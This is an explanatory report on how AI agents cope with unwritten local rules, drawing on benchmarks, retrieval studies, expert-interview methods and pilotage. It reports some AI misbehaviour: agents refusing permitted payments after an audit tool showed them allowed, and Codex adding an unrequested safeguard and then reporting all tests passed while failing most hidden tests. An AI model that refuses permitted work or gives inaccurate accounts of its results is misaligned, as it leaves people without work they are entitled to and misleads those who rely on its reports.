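Extra training on traps reduced one model's violations from 68% to 22%, but its accuracy on direct questions dropped from 76% to 69%, which the researchers attribute to the model overreacting to sensitive words. Adding questions from an international survey of people's values reduced this problem. The study's two error rates come from differently worded questions, so they don't give a true paired score, and every model tested is either small or a few generations old. Giving offence is also usually less serious than giving the wrong dose. Still, as with Gemini in the household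 test, the model could answer a direct question about the danger but overlooked it while helping with something else.

### Hazards that leave no cue

A person with good general knowledge could spot the danger in any of these tests by reading what the agent can see. The household test lists the burner's temperature, and the customer file contains the phone numbers. The request mentions the green hat, and travel guides explain what it means.

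The same holds for *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), although it tests unspoken rules. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro a picture of a simulated scene and a goal, such as crossing a road. The models' plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the relevant social rule, such as using the crosswalk visible in the picture, only 24.7% of the time. Gemini improved more when given a written description of the relevant objects than when given a list of general social rules, so its main difficulty was identifying what mattered in the scene.

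The six o'clock dose is different because the words "once daily" look the same on a prescribing screen that will schedule the second dose badly and on one that won't. A pair built from those two hospitals would show the agent identical screens, so by the same-prompt limit described earlier, it could get both halves right at most 25% of the time, by guessing. A useful test of such a hazard has to give the agent some way to find out about it, such as a record to search or colleagues to watch.

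No published benchmark seems to do this for an unwritten local hazard. Two from the autumn of 2026 come close.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, tested agents on 300 pairs of cases, with the same request and tools in both halves of each pair. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay $42,800, and the person who approved the payment has a limit of $30,000 in one half and $50,000 in the other. When the agent could see all the facts, GPT-6-Luna carried out the forbidden action in 3.0% of the pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5.3%. When the researchers removed critical facts from the tools' replies, the figures rose to 21.0% and 33.3%. The higher figures count a pair as a failure if the agent failed under any of the omissions tried. On average, GPT-6-Luna failed in about 8% of the trials.

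The researchers then added an audit tool that supplied all the missing facts on request. Unsafe actions fell back to 3.0% for GPT-6-Luna and 15.3% for Claude Haiku 5.5. But the agents often didn't use the tool, or refused even after it showed that the action was allowed. GPT-6-Luna looked up the facts and then got both halves right only 30.5% of the time, and the best of the ten models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 58.4%. GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are the small, fast models in their families, so larger models may do better.

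These facts are hidden, but they are written down. The payment limit is stored in a database, and anyone who has worked in an office knows that such limits exist and can think to check. A new doctor has no similar reason to ask what time the computer assigns to "once daily".

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn a rule it could not have known in advance. The model is placed in a simulated community, such as a café, with an arbitrary rule about which door to use or how to queue. Nobody states the rule, but anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everyone can see. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule from its own crosses and what the others do. It then has to complete new errands without breaking the rule once.

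Claude Opus 5 succeeded 55.3% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded 90.7% of the time, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it. The human score was 88.0%, but it uses the best human performance on each rule, so an average person would presumably score lower.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, which with a real hazard could mean causing harm before learning the rule. They learned less from seeing others get a cross, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a wrong theory while other members of the community made 173 moves that contradicted it without a penalty, and gave it up only when it received a cross itself.

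The rules in *NormGym* are harmless, and the crosses are much better feedback than a ward would give about an early dose of gentamicin. The crosses appear at once, and Li and colleagues made sure that the newcomer could see at least one other member of the community break the rule.

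## Does giving a model the local documents solve the problem?

Only partly. Before the ward pharmacist's warning about the six o'clock dose can change what the agent does for bed 12, somebody has to get it out of her, write it down and keep it up to date. The agent then has to find it while placing the order, and apply it correctly. If each of those five steps works nine times out of ten, and they fail independently, the warning gets through about 59% of the time:

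0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Better search software improves only one of the five factors, and most published tests cover only one or two of them.

### What experts leave out

People leave out a lot when they describe their own work, even when they are trying to teach it. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the background clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

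The interviews behind that list used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide as they work. Typically, an interviewer asks an expert to list the steps of a task, then goes back through each step, asking what the expert looks at, what would make them do something else, and what beginners get wrong. The interviewer repeats this with other experts, merges the answers, and asks the experts to correct the result.

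In Sullivan and colleagues' study, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with this kind of prompting, so each still left out about a third. If three experts each missed 34% of the steps independently, all three would miss only about 4% (0.34³ ≈ 0.04). Their omissions probably aren't independent, though, because people in a trade tend not to mention the habits they all share. The study also had only three surgeons, and its list can't include a step that no interviewee mentioned.

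A critical-incident interview starts from a real event instead of the task in general. The psychologist John Flanagan described the technique in 1954, after using it with American military pilots. Gary Klein and colleagues later developed a version with four passes. First, the expert picks an incident and tells the story. Second, she and the interviewer build a timeline. Third, the interviewer stops at each decision to ask what she noticed and what else she considered. Finally, the interviewer asks what a less experienced person would have done, or what she would have done if some detail had been different.

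Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used this method with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could often tell that a premature baby had an infection before test results confirmed it. More than a third of the signs the nurses described were missing from the medical and nursing literature. So if someone asks about particular nights, the night nurse can probably put into words some of their sense that a patient is getting worse.

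If asked about the last dose that went wrong, the ward pharmacist would very likely mention the six o'clock dose, which she might never bring up if asked how she checks an order. Asking about incidents is less useful for precautions that always work, since they leave no incident to discuss. It also can't make people share knowledge they have reasons to withhold.

### Meta's attempt to write it down

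Meta (2026) described an attempt to collect unwritten knowledge for coding agents without interviewing anyone. One of its data-processing pipelines has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages, and agents that worked on it often produced code that ran but was subtly wrong. Meta had more than 50 specialised AI agents read the files and answer five questions about each part of the code: what it does, how people usually change it, which hidden patterns cause failures, what depends on it, and what unwritten knowledge is buried in the comments. Other agents turned the answers into 59 short guides and reviewed them in three rounds.

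The guides record more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code. For example, dozens of values marked "deprecated" must never be removed, because old data still depends on them. In most software, deleting deprecated values is safe, routine cleanup, but here it would cause damage.

These patterns were evidently scattered where a newcomer wouldn't find them, though Meta's claim that nobody had written any of them down before can't be quite right if some came from comments in the code. The method can recover only knowledge that has left traces in files. An agent that could read the hospital's prescribing software might well find the setting that puts once-daily drugs at six in the morning, but the same method wouldn't reveal the soft ground by the crane crew's east gate.

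The results are preliminary. On six tasks, agents with the guides needed about 40% fewer tool calls, and guidance that used to take about two days of research and consultation took about 30 minutes. The reviewing agents' scores for the guides rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Meta gives no figures for how often agents broke something with and without the guides, which matters most for safety.

Meta also warns that out-of-date guides do more harm than having none. It gives no measurements to support this, but it runs automated jobs every few weeks to check the guides for broken file references and gaps. A hospital would find such checks harder to automate, because software can check whether a file still exists but not whether the bacteria on a ward have changed since someone last revised the formulary. Even a correct note can become dangerous. If the hospital fixed its prescribing software,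 an agent that still followed the pharmacist's old warning might move a dose that was already at the right time. Recording a date, an owner and, as Kletz advised, the reason for the rule would at least let someone notice that the note no longer applied.

### Finding the right page of the guideline

Retrieval software usually cuts documents into short pieces and computes an embedding (a list of numbers that reflects meaning) for each one. It does the same with the question, then returns the pieces whose embeddings are most similar. For a question *q* and a piece of text *d*, a common measure is

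similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

which is largest when the two lists point in the same direction. This works well if the passage that matters resembles the question. An order for gentamicin resembles passages about gentamicin, but a note headed "Default administration times" may not mention the drug at all. To find it, the agent would have to search for how the computer schedules doses, and it has no particular reason to.

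Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, tested retrieval on almost exactly the kind of document that the agent for bed 12 needs. They split the antimicrobial guide of the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo into 249 pieces and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model. Twenty doctors tried the system on ten invented cases.

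The abstract reports that the system retrieved the appropriate protocol in 83% of cases. According to the results section, however, the system retrieved a protocol for 100 of the 120 responses, and only 71% of those were judged correct, or about 59% of all 120. Morales and colleagues attribute the wrong antibiotic recommendations mostly to the search, which failed to find the right protocol when doctors worded their questions in certain ways.

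Even the 59% is uncertain, because twenty doctors with ten cases each should have produced 200 responses and 80 are missing. The study also didn't test GPT-4 without the guide, so it can't show how much the guide helped. Older models without local documents did poorly at similar work. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review, found that their answers matched specialists' answers about half the time on average. In two of the studies it covers, 13% and 16% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate.

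*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a German study, tested the same models with and without retrieval on questions from a guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery. With retrieval, the share of answers containing invented content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy improved mainly for the weaker models, while the gains for strong ones were small or not significant. On 20 questions from a second guideline, the share of answers with invented content fell from 40% to 4%. An automated judge scored the answers. Every question had an answer in the guideline, which makes the task easier than most ward work.

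Naming a guideline in the prompt is no substitute for providing its text. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, prompted two small models to follow the German cancer guideline first and European guidance second, but provided neither text. The models produced advice for 17 real patients, which hospital specialists rated after making their own decisions. The specialists flagged potentially hazardous content in 27% of their ratings of Gemma 3 12B and 17% of those of gpt-oss-20b. In one case, though, Gemma pointed out a scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the specialists changed their recommendation. Both models ran on an ordinary laptop, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models would perform.

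These results and the neuroradiology study, in which attaching guidelines raised accuracy to between 80 and 90%, suggest that models do much better when given the right page. But search often fails to retrieve it, as CrossLex also found for legal texts.

### A bank with 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) separates finding documents from using them, to test how much perfect search would help. It gives agents 97 customer-service tasks at an invented bank with 698 documents on its products, internal rules and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. An agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should. The average task needs about 19 documents and nine or ten actions.

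| How the agent got the documents | Best result |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | about 12% |
| The agent searches for itself | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| Only the documents the task needs | 39.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of the tasks at best when it had to search, and 39.7% when Shi and colleagues handed it the right documents. Perfect search would therefore have removed only about a fifth of its failures:

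(75.3 − 60.3) / 75.3 ≈ 20%

The rest came from how it used the documents. Across all the models, about 23% of the failures involved assuming what a vague request meant instead of checking, and about 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. For example, the bank rejects any request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, so if an agent files the customer's dispute first, as asked, the bank will reject the credit limit request. Some agents also believed customers who said a dispute had been approved when the system showed it was still under review.

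Small errors compound over a long task, as they did in the household plans, but these failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. When Claude had the right documents, it completed 26.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. If it had had the same 39.7% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been about 2.5% (0.397⁴). So it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, and a hospital would learn more by testing each important rule several times than by looking at an average score.

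Newer models do better. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a later version of the test, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, at the start of December 2026. Two other models were within a percentage point. The top score is roughly double the original best, but the best agent still fails about half of the tasks.

The data company Surge AI tests a related ability with HANDBOOK.md, a set of 65 tasks in simulated companies. The agent has to follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages throughout a long job. For example, a manager must approve any expense over $5,000 in a particular channel. The main finding is that agents do not reliably follow such rules, as Notes by Lex reports in *LLM Agents Do Not Reliably Follow Company Policies*.

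### Instruction files for coding agents

Software developers have the most experience of giving agents local rules. Many projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects with such instructions and found at least one rule in 98.2% of them. About half told the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

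These files don't seem to make agents much better at completing tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on tasks from public software projects. On 138 tasks from lesser-known projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by AI lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant. The AI-written files increased costs by more than 20%, because agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

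Meta argues that research of this kind used famous projects such as Django, which are already in models' training data, whereas its own pipeline is private. That criticism is fair for some of the tests, but Gloaguen and colleagues included the lesser-known projects partly to address it, and the AI-written files didn't help there either. Their result doesn't rule out a benefit for code like Meta's, though, because those projects are still public and the researchers had rewritten each task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied some of what the file would have added.

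*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) examined why the files make so little difference. In 288 runs on 17 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of the time without a file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% without and 57% with. The study was too small to detect modest effects. Khatri found that in the runs that nearly succeeded, the agents had usually made engineering mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented.

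One local fact did seem to change Claude's behaviour. A project's file warned that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it. Khatri found this by looking back over a handful of tasks, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the rest of the evidence. A document helps only if the problem is a missing fact, as it is with the six o'clock dose.

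Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally obeyed the files. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, got a more worrying result from real projects. They wrote programs to check whether agents' changes complied with 2,053 separate instructions. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%.

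The typical instruction applied to only three changes, but small numbers alone don't explain the split. If agents had a 60% chance of following any instruction each time, about 9% of instructions checked five times would be either always or never followed (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). The actual share among instructions checked at least five times was 86%.

Faulty checks could produce the same pattern, however. The researchers examined 94 of their checking programs by hand and found that 27 did not test the instruction properly. A common fault was treating an example in the file as a strict requirement, which would make an agent appear to break the rule every time. In the worst case, this could account for most of the 37.3%. Other faults make the agents look more compliant than they were, because many of the programs counted a rule as followed when they found no evidence either way. The true share of ignored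 instructions is therefore quite uncertain. Many rules also can't be checked this way. If an agent was told to run a test before finishing, for example, the finished code doesn't show whether it did.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

The best evidence from live use comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied Penda's assistant, AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda adapted the assistant's instructions to local guidelines and to the diseases its clinicians see. The assistant reads the electronic record at set points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should look at the advice before going on, but the clinician still decides what to do.

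The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the assistant and others didn't. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Installing the software did not by itself get clinicians to resolve more warnings. Early on, clinicians with the assistant left a red warning unresolved at the end of roughly 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't see the warnings. The share fell to about 20% after Penda had colleagues coach them and tracked how they used the assistant.

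These are good results for a tool that gives a model local rules, but they don't show how much the local rules contributed, since no group of clinicians used an unadapted version. The reviewing doctors also judged visits from the written record, so some of the largest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI helped run the study. PATH, a global health non-profit, then set up a randomised trial with Penda to test whether patients do better with the tool.

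A clinician who knew the clinic's stock and habits also read each suggestion from Penda's assistant and could ignore it. The agent for bed 12 has no such reviewer.

### When the official procedure is the dangerous one

Documents record what an institution decided people should do, and sometimes that decision is wrong. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure had workers gather in the accommodation block and wait for rescue. An agent that knew only the manual would have told everyone to do the same. But smoke kept helicopters from landing. Many of those who waited died there, while many of the 61 survivors had found their own way to the sea.

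Less dramatic cases are surely more common. An agent that retrieves a protocol has no way to tell that the staff have quietly abandoned it, and if it follows the protocol exactly, it may do something nobody there has tried for years.

But the written procedure is often safer than what staff actually do. Poon and colleagues (2010) compared hospital units before and after they introduced barcode checks for medicines. Excluding timing errors, mistakes in giving drugs fell from 11.5% of doses to 6.8%. Nurses who scan a spare barcode from the doorframe lose part of that protection, even if they have understandable reasons. An agent that learned from what staff do instead of from the policy could learn to skip the check.

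Replacing the documents with a record of actual practice would only exchange one set of errors for another. Comparing the two would be more useful. If the pharmacist changes nine out of ten orders that follow the protocol, someone should find out why, and then correct either the protocol or the habit. This is slow and requires a person with the authority to change the protocol.

### Does a partial manual make an agent overconfident?

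An agent that has only some of the local documents may answer from whatever it finds, when with none it might have said that it didn't know the local rule. Joren and colleagues at Google tested this in *Sufficient Context* (2024) by giving models passages that did not contain enough information to answer the question. With no passages, Gemma, a small model, mostly declined to answer and gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions. That rose to 66.1% when it had insufficient passages.

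This seems to contradict the German surgery study, where retrieval cut invented content to 4%, but that study asked only about matters its guideline covered. Suppose that a manual covers a share *c* of the cases an agent meets. If it lowers the error rate by *g* in those cases and raises it by *h* in the others, it reduces errors overall only if

*c* × *g* > (1 − *c*) × *h*

If *g* were 38 percentage points, as in the German study, and *h* were 56, as for Gemma, the manual would have to cover about 60% of cases before it did more good than harm. These figures come from different models and kinds of question, so 60% is only an illustration. Newer models may also be much better at recognising that a passage doesn't answer the question. But a hospital that tests its agent only on questions the protocols cover will not measure *h*.

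Dhuri (2026) found a different kind of false confidence in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, which used hidden tests to check the work of four coding agents with and without a one-page rules file. With the file, three agents scored within 2.5 percentage points of their scores without it, but OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file told agents to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and also to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks didn't ask for the safeguard, but Codex added it anyway. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when it had failed more than half of the hidden ones.

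The tests Codex had written did pass, so it wasn't lying. But it had broken one local rule to follow another, then checked its work against its own reading of both. A neutral file of the same length did no damage. The study is small. Dhuri ran each combination once, and all 11 steps came from four projects where later steps built on earlier ones. Dhuri also decided which of the two conflicting rules should take priority, and a developer who cared more about duplicate payments might have preferred Codex's answer.

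Documents can also make the people who use an agent too confident in it. In São Paulo, about 59% of the hospital system's responses were correct, but the doctors gave it an average of 5 out of 5 for making them more confident in their choice of antibiotic, and 1 out of 5 for the statement that they did not trust its answers.

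## What should an agent do when it cannot know the local rules?

Even an agent with good documents will sometimes have to place an order without knowing whether a local rule applies. Ports and railways have long had the same problem with skilled people who are new to a place, and they treat them as unsafe until somebody has checked their local knowledge.

### Harbour pilots and train drivers

Britain has had compulsory pilotage since an act of 1812, according to the legal service i-law. Under the current law, the *Pilotage Act 1987*, a harbour authority can decide which ships need a pilot and in which waters. Those ships must carry either an authorised pilot or a deck officer who holds an exemption certificate for that area and ship. A master who carries on without either after a pilot has offered to take charge can be fined, however experienced he is.

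The authority sets the qualifications for its own pilots, which include local knowledge, and it can make officers sit an examination before it exempts them. In the United States, the Coast Guard requires applicants for a federal pilot's licence to draw a chart of the route from memory. Passing in one port doesn't qualify a pilot for another. A New South Wales act of 1971 treated a pilot who worked outside the port named on his licence as if he were not a pilot.

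The pilot directs the ship's course, but the master stays in command. Stornoway Port Authority's *Pilotage* describes the pilot's job in that Scottish harbour as advising and assisting the master. *Pilotage Law* (Youde, 2014) explains that the owner and master also remain liable for any damage.

It is hard to show how many accidents pilots prevent. Authorities tend to require pilots where the water is most dangerous, so a simple comparison of accident rates would make them look less effective than they are. Pilots don't prevent every accident. The tanker *Sea Empress* had one on board when it ran aground off Milford Haven in 1996 and spilled about 72,000 tonnes of crude oil.

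Train drivers have to learn each line before they drive it alone. An Australian standard, RISSB's *AS 7454 Management of Network Route Competence*, describes this as a mixture of studying the route and its risks and getting practical experience on it. British drivers typically ride with colleagues, drive under supervision and pass an assessment before they sign to say they know the route. That sign-off can lapse if they don't work the line for some months. When a driver has to take a train over a line they don't know, a colleague who knows it rides in the cab.

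RSSB's *Management of Route Knowledge* (2020), from the British rail industry's safety body, sets out how companies should train and assess drivers in route knowledge. An earlier version, RSSB's *Rail Industry Standard for Management of Route Knowledge*, added requirements for drivers who transfer in or work on zero-hours contracts, after a recommendation from accident investigators. Many of those drivers would be experienced but working somewhere unfamiliar.

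Railways supplement drivers' memory with written information and radio contact. EU rules provide for a *Route Book* that describes the lines and lineside equipment a driver will encounter, and RSSB calls the cab radio a driver's "best friend" when a movement is rare or unclear.

There is no good measurement of how much route learning reduces accidents either, but there are accidents where it was missing. At Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999, a driver who had qualified 13 days earlier passed a red signal, causing a collision that killed 31 people. Other drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years, and nobody seems to have told him this during his training. He was new to driving as well as to the route, and the signal was hard to see, so his lack of local knowledge was only part of the cause.

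### When asking is worth it

An agent that doesn't know the local rules has four options. For bed 12, it could place the gentamicin order (act), send the ward pharmacist a question (ask), place the order and note its assumption that the second dose will come 24 hours after the first (state an assumption), or leave the order for a person to write (hand over).

A simple rule covers the choice between acting and asking. Let *q* be the chance that an unknown local rule makes the action harmful, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If it asks, gets the right answer and follows it, the cost is just *c*. So asking pays when

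*q* × *L* > *c*

The quantities need a common unit, such as the minutes of staff time the hospital would give up to avoid the loss. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that asking the pharmacist takes 3 minutes, that a badly timed dose of gentamicin is equivalent to a loss of 3,000 minutes on average (most do no lasting damage, but a few are very serious), and that there is a 5% chance that a local rule or quirk will cause one. Acting without asking then has an expected loss of 150 minutes, so the agent should ask. For a single dose of paracetamol, with a 2% chance of a problem equivalent to 30 minutes, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

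*L* is smaller when someone can undo the action. Let *H* be the harm if the mistake stands, *R* the cost of putting it right, and *u* the chance that someone notices and corrects it in time. Then

*L* = *u* × *R* + (1 − *u*) × *H*

| Gentamicin order (illustrative; *H* = 3,000 minutes, *R* = 10, *q* = 5%, *c* = 3) | *L* | *q* × *L* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks it | 3,000 | 150 | Ask |
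| Someone catches 90% of mistakes in time | 309 | 15 | Ask |
| Someone catches 99% of mistakes in time | 40 | 2 | Act |

When the possible harm is this large, the fact that an order on a screen seems easy to cancel justifies acting only if someone almost always catches the mistake.

The timing of a question also matters. The patient in bed 12 has an infection that seems to have reached the blood, so waiting an hour for an answer before the first dose could do more harm than the mistake. The second dose isn't due until six in the morning, so the agent can order the first and has most of the night to ask about the second. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, some tools only look things up or check them, while others change something. An agent that finishes looking up and checking before its first irreversible step can still ask, unlike the agents that cancelled a flight before they knew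 whether they could rebook it. Liu and colleagues also found that knowing when to hold back was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so a hospital can't assume that an agent that completes tasks well also knows when to hold back.

Stating an assumption takes less time than asking but helps only if someone reads the note and spots the error. If writing and reading the note takes half a minute and there is a 20% chance that someone corrects the mistake, the expected total for gentamicin is 0.5 + 0.8 × 150 = 120.5 minutes. That is less than the 150 minutes for acting silently but far more than the 3 minutes for asking.

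### Estimating a risk you don't know about

The weak point of the rule is *q*. An agent that has never heard of the six o'clock dose will see no reason to think that "once daily" could be dangerous, so it will put *q* close to zero and, following the rule, act. Models can probably apply the rule correctly once they have a probability. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested models on emergency triage and found that their decisions were generally consistent with the probabilities they gave. But those decisions can still be wrong if the probabilities are wrong.

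One stand-in for the missing knowledge is how much the rule is known to vary between places. Let *v* be the chance that the agent's usual answer differs from the local one, and *w* the share of such mismatches that do harm, so that *q* = *v* × *w*. For the agent's usual 7 milligrams of gentamicin per kilogram, *v* is about 85% among the British guidelines that use the drug. Nobody knows *w*. With the illustrative costs above, though, asking pays as long as more than about one mismatch in 850 does harm:

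*w* > *c* / (*v* × *L*) = 3 / (0.85 × 3,000) ≈ 0.12%

So a rough idea of *w* may be enough. But variability can still mislead an agent about when to ask. Hospitals disagree about many treatments that are equally safe, and an agent that asked about all of them would waste a lot of time. When almost every hospital follows the same rule, the one that differs can be more dangerous because nobody expects the difference. There are also no figures on how prescribing systems schedule "once daily".

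A hospital could also estimate *q* from its own records. Suppose that the pharmacist has had to correct *k* out of *n* earlier orders of the same kind. A formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and assumes that every rate was equally likely beforehand, gives

*q* ≈ (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no orders on record, this is one half, so a new agent would ask about nearly everything. After 100 orders without a correction, it is about 1%. With *c* at 3 and *L* at 3,000, the agent would need nearly 1,000 orders without a correction before it could stop asking about gentamicin. This is similar to how a train driver learns a route. But some mistakes, such as an early dose of gentamicin, might go unnoticed, and these would make the ward look safer than it is.

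Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use a measure that doesn't need *q*. They compare two possible worlds, one where a hidden fact holds and one where it doesn't, and look for the plan that does best in whichever world suits it worse. The loss that remains is called the regret:

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

If one plan is best in both worlds, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. For bed 12, the regret is zero for the time of the second dose, which the agent can write out, but not for the size of the dose, so only the size is worth asking about. This method doesn't require a probability, but someone still has to think of the fact before comparing the two worlds.

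### Do models ask when something is missing?

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test of this in medicine. It has 5,000 health conversations, with marking criteria written by physicians. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as noticing that key information is missing and asking for whatever would help most. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, with negative results counted as zero.

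The marking doesn't always reward asking for more context. In one example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and their oxygen level is falling. The answer gets 5 points for not asking for unnecessary context, but misses the other 5 because it doesn't send the patient for emergency care early and clearly.

*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) left the original HealthBench out of its index of medical benchmarks because current models score so similarly on it. It used HealthBench Professional instead, a later set of 525 queries from clinicians. The ten highest-ranked models in the index met a median of 66.1% of the criteria for gathering and clarifying information, weighted by points. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 74.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest score of the ten, 55.2%. This was the weakest of the eight kinds of criterion for seven of the ten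 models. The ten models' highest median, 79.7%, was for adapting to the patient's context and the resources available.

These scores are fairly good, and models have been improving. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than older models, and less often than physicians who wrote their own answers. It also failed less often to tailor its answer to local healthcare. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, however. HealthBench's questions about missing context also mostly concern the patient, such as their symptoms or other medicines, so a model could do very well on them without asking how the hospital's computer schedules a dose.

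Models are worse at getting information from a person than from a file. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) tested 14 models on both. They scored 59 to 78% when the answer was in the patient's records, but 29 to 51% when they had to interview the patient.

The test by Tang and colleagues comes closest to the problem of unwritten local rules. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows facts missing from the records. Some are that day's accidents or changes, while others are standing rules that staff know but nobody wrote down, such as "our vans hold 60 crates at most". The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, so the agent can't ask "any other constraints?" and get the whole list. Each plan gets a loss between 0 (the best possible plan) and 1 (a plan that can't be carried out).

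| Model | Questions per task | First plans that can't be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly plan well once they had the facts, so most of the loss came from what they failed to find out. They were also poor at choosing questions. Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a fact that sounds just as important but doesn't change it. For example, a plan may fail if one vehicle returns early but be unaffected if another does. Models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the paired facts that didn't. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average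 of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

Plans improved after the operator rejected them, and the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. But the first plan matters more on a ward, where the first sign of a mistake may be a patient with damaged kidneys.

Tang and colleagues' test bans open questions, which makes it harder than an ordinary conversation. For hazards that the agent can't guess, a broad question about past incidents, of the kind asked in a critical-incident interview, may work better than a precise one.

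### Can models learn to ask?

Developers can apparently train models to ask more questions. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model trained to interview patients. On 303 simulated cases, the model scored 74.9 for its questioning, 12.4 points more than GPT-5.2-High and over 20 more than hospital physicians with at least five years' experience. The model's developer also designed the test, which counts how many items the interviewer covers from a checklist of 20 to 35. Busy physicians have good reasons not to ask about 35 things, so part of the gap may reflect their efficiency.

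Just telling a model to ask clarifying questions has had mixed results. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which such direct instructions made models perform worse. But the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that all four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with a prompt to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer. That prompt also told the models to give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible, so they could ask and still help. This may explain the better result, though the models were also newer.

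Training can also teach a model when not to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a reward that depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked about it. But someone first has to label the requests as ambiguous or clear, and a person who had never worked on this ward would label "gentamicin, once daily" as clear.

### The costs of asking too often

Many of the questions agents ask don't help them learn what they haven't been told. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks where users wanted information, which had most of the omissions, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, and no other model more than 5%. Across all models and kinds of task, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while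 53% were about something the user had already said and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

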